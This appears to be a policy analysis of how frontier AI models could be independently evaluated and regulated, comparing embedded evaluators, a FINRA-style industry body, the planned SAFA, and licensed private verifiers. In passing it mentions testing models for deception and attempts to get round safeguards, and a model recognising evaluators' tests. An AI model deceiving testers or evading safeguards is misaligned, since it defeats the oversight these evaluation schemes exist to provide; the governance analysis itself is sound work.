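Two open letters from autumn 2026 address the terms on which outsiders work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, published "Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators" in September, with more than 200 signatures from academics, civil society and people who evaluate or audit AI. Researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote "Trust Needs Evidence". In October, 141 people signed it, including some from companies and governments.

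Pielemeier, who compared the letters, found that both groups want shared standards. The evaluators want more standardised conditions for credible evaluation, and want someone to codify and enforce them. The think-tank researchers want results that are comparable across countries. If each company negotiates its own terms, one evaluator may get three weeks with an internal model and another three days with the public version, and both could truthfully report finding nothing serious.

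Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to have them. Kaplan wants them to test internal models that the public can't use. This could solve the problem of checks that come only at launch, after a company has already used a model in its own research.

The METR reviews suggest that an evaluator most needs access to the strongest internal model, the raw test records and the evidence behind any redaction. It also needs enough time, and the right to publish a conclusion that the company dislikes. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Two weeks may be enough to run existing tests, but AISI needed five months to build its hardest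 simulated network, so evaluators would have to prepare their tests before the model was ready.

#### Who checks the evaluators?

Evaluators have their own interests. They compete for access, and a company can refuse to work with a harsh critic. People also move between evaluators, think tanks and AI companies, so an evaluator may be reviewing a future employer. Some people who signed the letters would get more work if governments adopted their demands.

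Evaluators' funding can push them the other way, since those who depend on funders worried about AI may have a reason to find something worrying. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, invited grant applications for work on capability evaluations because it thought the evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. Such funding is no reason to dismiss evaluators' findings, just as an engineer's salary is no reason to dismiss a test. METR relied on Anthropic for access and still published a review that was quite critical of the company, though it agreed with the company's main conclusion.

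Giving evaluators a legal right to access models would help, because a company could not then punish them by withdrawing access. Evaluators could also disclose their funders and recent employers, and publish their methods where this would not help an attacker. A company should not always be able to choose the same evaluator.

Two evaluators help only if they work differently. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If they use the same prompts and tools, and the model recognises both tests, the chance could be close to 30%. A second evaluator with its own methods, and preferably a different funder, is therefore much more useful than one that repeats the first evaluator's work.

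## Could an industry body under government supervision set the rules?

An industry-funded body could probably write and update good safety tests if a government agency with its own experts had to approve the thresholds. American finance has worked similarly for decades, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a version for AI in July 2026. But the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by September had no government supervision, and without it companies don't have to join or obey.

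### How brokers regulate one another

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article by a Harvard law student (Thomas, 2026), describes how it works. A firm must join FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 have. Industry fees cover its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

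FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and how firms treat their customers. The SEC must approve major changes before they take effect. It first allows a period for public comment, and the whole process often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC also sets rules for FINRA's board, and currently requires most directors to be independent of the industry.

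FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it for good. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested that the United States set up a standards body along these lines. It would work as follows:

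1. The body chooses benchmarks, and a model that scores high enough on them counts as "Frontier-class". The developer's country doesn't matter, nor does it matter whether the weights are open. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The industry pays most of the cost, so that the body can hire leading experts and afford the computing power for large tests.
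3. Developers voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk areas, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
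6. After release, developers work with the body to fix critical weaknesses.

The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model on the answers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all wanted outside testing before release, governed by a single system.

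The proposal is much more specific about methods than about thresholds. The benchmarks in the first step determine only which models the body tests. Hassabis doesn't say what result would count as a pass in the fifth step, or who would decide how much danger is acceptable. The body would presumably decide that unless Congress intervened.

He also doesn't say who would decide that the tests were robust enough to become compulsory, or by when. The companies paying for the body might welcome a finding that the tests needed more work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

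### The government drops out

The idea quickly found supporters. Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported it, Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering such a regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the new body.

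The plan then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's article for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It also reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body.

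The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working title was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

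SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It would also accredit auditors, which could fill one of the gaps auditors found in the September accord. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, the government's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources. 李 adds that the organisers did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later.

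That was still the plan in the latest detailed reports, from late September. Nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. As of early December 2026, Congress has given no industry body authority over AI releases, and the main bills before it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department instead. A developer could therefore leave SAFA and keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage that leaves FINRA has to stop trading. This makes SAFA as planned more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, than like FINRA.

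### Why supervision might work

Thomas wants Congress to require every frontier developer to join a body that a new federal agency would supervise. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could become that body. The body would focus on catastrophic risks and leave matters such as copyright and job losses to others.

One advantage of an industry body is speed. Congress may take years to amend a law, while FINRA can make a minor change at once. Thomas would let the AI body update benchmarks and test protocols in the same way, though the agency could suspend a change. Larger changes would go through public comment and need agency approval. Fast updates suit test methods well because the methods go out of date quickly.

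A change of test method can also move a threshold, though. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and the body replaces the tasks with harder ones but keeps the threshold at 50. A model that solved 60 of the old tasks might solve only 35 of the new ones and avoid the safeguards without being any safer. If the body changed its tests every three months and the agency had 60 days to object, a more lenient test could be in use for two of those three months before the agency objected. The body could reduce this problem by running both versions on the same models and telling the agency whether any result changed.

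The body could also pay better than a government agency. Industry fees would let it offer market salaries, and developers could lend it safety researchers for its technical committees. If five developers each paid $60 million a year, the body would have $300 million, 20 times CAISI's $15 million budget.

Thomas mainly argues that compulsory membership would put rivals on equal terms, so that none of them could win customers by cutting its tests short. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a threshold on a test for biological risks must complete further safety tests before deployment. If the developer skips them, the body can suspend the model and impose fines that have the force of federal law.

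The rules would put developers on equal terms only in the American market. Kahn points out that they could reach foreign developers who want American customers, but not a government that builds a dangerous model for its own military. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry pays for, so they want those governments to have seats on it. They also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models, including those a company uses only internally.

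### Could the largest companies control it?

Independent directors are the usual protection against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Thomas would give each member company a seat on the board and add independent directors whom the agency approves. With five member companies, an independent majority would require at least six independent directors, making a board of 11. If the five companies voted together, they would need only one independent director's vote for a majority.

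Nguyen and colleagues also worry about "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire conflicts of interest and gradually stop putting the public first. They compare industry funding to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would at least be visible. Nguyen and colleagues go further and propose that no AI company pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Industry money would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Companies would commit funds and access for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either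 one. This seems the better answer, and it may not be very expensive, because writing a definition takes much less computing power than testing a model.

Smaller companies have a different fear. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has an interest too. Thomas thinks the risk is small because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs would keep out few newcomers.

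That may be true of costs, but some rules could exclude a rival no matter how much money it had. If the body required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, no developer that published its weights could comply. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but companies that sell only closed models would gain from it, so they should not decide whether to adopt it.

#### A dozen members instead of 3,000

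FINRA can risk displeasing most of its members because each one supplies, on average, about $430,000 of its budget, or 0.03%. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, so each would supply about 8% on average. Compulsory membership would stop a company from leaving in protest, but the plan for SAFA does not include it.

Thomas argues that having few frontier developers would also help, because the public and the agency could watch each one closely, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide a huge fraud among thousands of brokers. Violations would probably be easier to notice but might be harder to punish, since suspending one of a few leading models could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on it.

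#### FINRA's own record

Critics accuse FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". In the first year, FINRA applied the label to no firms, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms involved in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but the gap is large.

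Thomas responds that financial regulators have learned from scandals. In 1994, researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC later required more diverse boards, with seats for the public. After Madoff's fraud, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of supervised self-regulation outweigh its known weaknesses.

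These reforms all came after investors had lost money, but investors can recover some of their losses. Thomas himself argues that AI rules have to prevent harms that nobody can reverse or compensate for. An AI body could copy the later version of FINRA from the start, but it would probably have undiscovered weaknesses of its own.

### Can a private body use public power?

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private organisations. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate if public officials keep the final say. This limit matters for AI because blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars.

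The Cato Institute describes how the SEC's control over self-regulation grew. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government held its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". Congress gave the SEC much more authority in 1975, including more power to change the private bodies' rules and review their disciplinary decisions. More recently, in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

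Cato argues that a private body with little supervision uses public power without being accountable for it, but that close supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Thomas would give the agency the final say over both rules and punishments. Cato would instead have private experts write tests, run them and recommend repairs, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to suspend a model or exclude a developer. This might preserve most of the industry body's speed. If five developers each released four models a year and the body objected to one release in ten, the agency would review only two cases a year.

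The hard part is deciding what a company may do during the review. Some customers may lose money if a brokerage stays open for another month while the SEC considers its appeal. But if a developer publishes a model's weights during an appeal, the agency can't reverse the release even if it rules against the developer. Cato suggests that Congress set deadlines for these reviews and decide in advance whether a company may deploy a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals. For open weights, requiring the developer to wait would be safer.

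#### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to hold back their next models for three months, even for safety reasons, customers could complain that the companies had denied them better products. Thomas explains that FINRA can coordinate rival brokers without this problem because Congress wrote its structure into law.

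SAFA would have no such law behind it. Agreeing on a common test would probably carry less legal risk for its members than agreeing on a common delay, because shared standards can help customers compare products. But standard-setters can still break competition law, and the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in 1982 in a case involving its boiler code. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis envisages would carry the most legal risk, so it would probably need a statute or a government order.

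#### Results that are too dangerous to publish

Nguyen and colleagues observe that FINRA's inspectors have never had to handle a finding that was itself a national security secret. An industry body for AI would produce such findings regularly. For example, a report listing the steps a model took to break into a certain kind of power station would help an attacker. The body would also have early access to every leading developer's models, which would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

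If the government classifies nearly everything, outsiders will be unable to judge the industry body's work. Keeping the body away from classified subjects, however, may leave the most serious abilities untested. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances could tell the testers what hostile governments are trying to do, without writing the tests itself.

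They want these levels in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. The White House's refusal to release its own framework for AI models, including the threshold, suggests they are right to worry.

### Who would supervise the supervisors?

Most of these replies depend on an agency that understands the tests well enough to reject a bad one. The SEC knows how to check that a private body follows fair procedures, but its staff are not virologists. CAISI has more relevant expertise, but its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic.

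An agency that lacks experts would have to take the industry body's word for most things, much as federal regulators relied on Boeing's judgement of the 737 MAX software. Developers would then be setting the thresholds in practice, whatever the law said. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but insists that government must ultimately set the standards because companies that might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them".

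Thomas's and ARI's proposals are more similar than they appear, since both give the government the final decision. But who drafts the thresholds still matters, because an agency that has to reject a weak threshold needs evidence and political courage, while one that writes the threshold itself can put the burden of argument on the companies. Government control also risks political abuse, a concern the June export controls raised. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

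### Licensed private verifiers

The government could also license several private verifiers and let developers choose among them. Thomas describes three versions. In "regulatory markets", a government-organised expert group sets mandatory standards, and a developer needs a licensed auditor's approval to deploy a model. Under "private governance", companies that join a certified private body get protection from some lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 813, which was pending when Thomas wrote in April 2026, would have a state commission license verifiers who could grant similar legal benefits to developers that join voluntarily.

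Unlike a single industry body, verifiers compete for customers, which gives them a reason to develop faster and cheaper tests, but also a reason to be lenient. Suppose a verifier expects $20 million in future profit from a developer, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will leave if the verifier fails its dangerous model. Failing the model would then cost the verifier $10 million on average. If the verifier's licence is worth $100 million, passing the model is more profitable whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 10%.

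A small verifier would be more tempted to be lenient. If the developer were its only client, the licence would be worth $20 million, and leniency would be profitable unless the chance of losing the licence was at least 50%. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, many verifiers would be in roughly this position.

A body with compulsory membership has less reason to please any one developer, because no developer can leave for another body. But its members may all want lower standards, and there is no rival body to show that its tests are poor.

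The private governance proposal tries to deal with leniency through shared punishment. If one member's safety failure leads the government to decertify the body, every member loses its legal protection, so careful companies have a reason to keep careless ones out. A similar shared risk made nuclear operators inspect one another seriously. But Thomas points out that shared punishment works poorly in small groups. If five developers were spread across three bodies, at least one body would have a single member, with no other members to put pressure on it.

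Thomas also objects that the government would have to run its own tests to check the verifiers' results, duplicating their work. But it would need to repeat only some of the tests. If it reran one in five of a verifier's tests, chosen at random, and reliably caught any false pass among them, the large verifier in the example would be better off being honest. The government could also assign verifiers to developers, which would remove most of the reward for leniency but weaken the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

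Cato's preferred design combines parts of both models. Congress would charter several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. A body for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the capability thresholds at which a model enters the system and a minimum testing standard for every body. Without that minimum, developers would look for the body with the weakest standards.

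### Who decides what under each design?

The designs differ more on thresholds than on methods. The table separates the threshold for deciding which models need testing from the one for deciding which results are acceptable.

| Design | Which models need testing | Which results are acceptable | Test methods | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised body (Thomas) | Congress | Body, agency approves | Body, agency can reverse changes | Body, with appeal to the agency and courts |
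| Standards body (Hassabis) | Body | Not specified, presumably the body | Body, at first with developers' help | Nobody at first, later the body |
| SAFA, as planned | Body | Not announced | Body | Nobody |
| Specialised bodies (Cato Institute) | CAISI | Bodies, above a federal minimum | Bodies, above a federal minimum | Federal agency |
| Licensed verifiers ("regulatory markets") | Government | Government's expert group | Mostly the verifiers | Verifier, by refusing approval |

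Private experts write most of the tests in every row. The regulatory-markets version gives the government the clearest control over acceptable results, because its expert group sets the standard before any developer hires a verifier. Thomas's version gives the agency a veto, which could provide just as much control or almost none, depending on the agency's staff.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a separately funded group write the safety specifications. They advise it to certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring, because a model can change after a test. This advice is sensible but incomplete. Similar certification made no clear difference to Responsible Care, and even a body with independent funding and excellent testers would need someone to tell it which results should stop a release.
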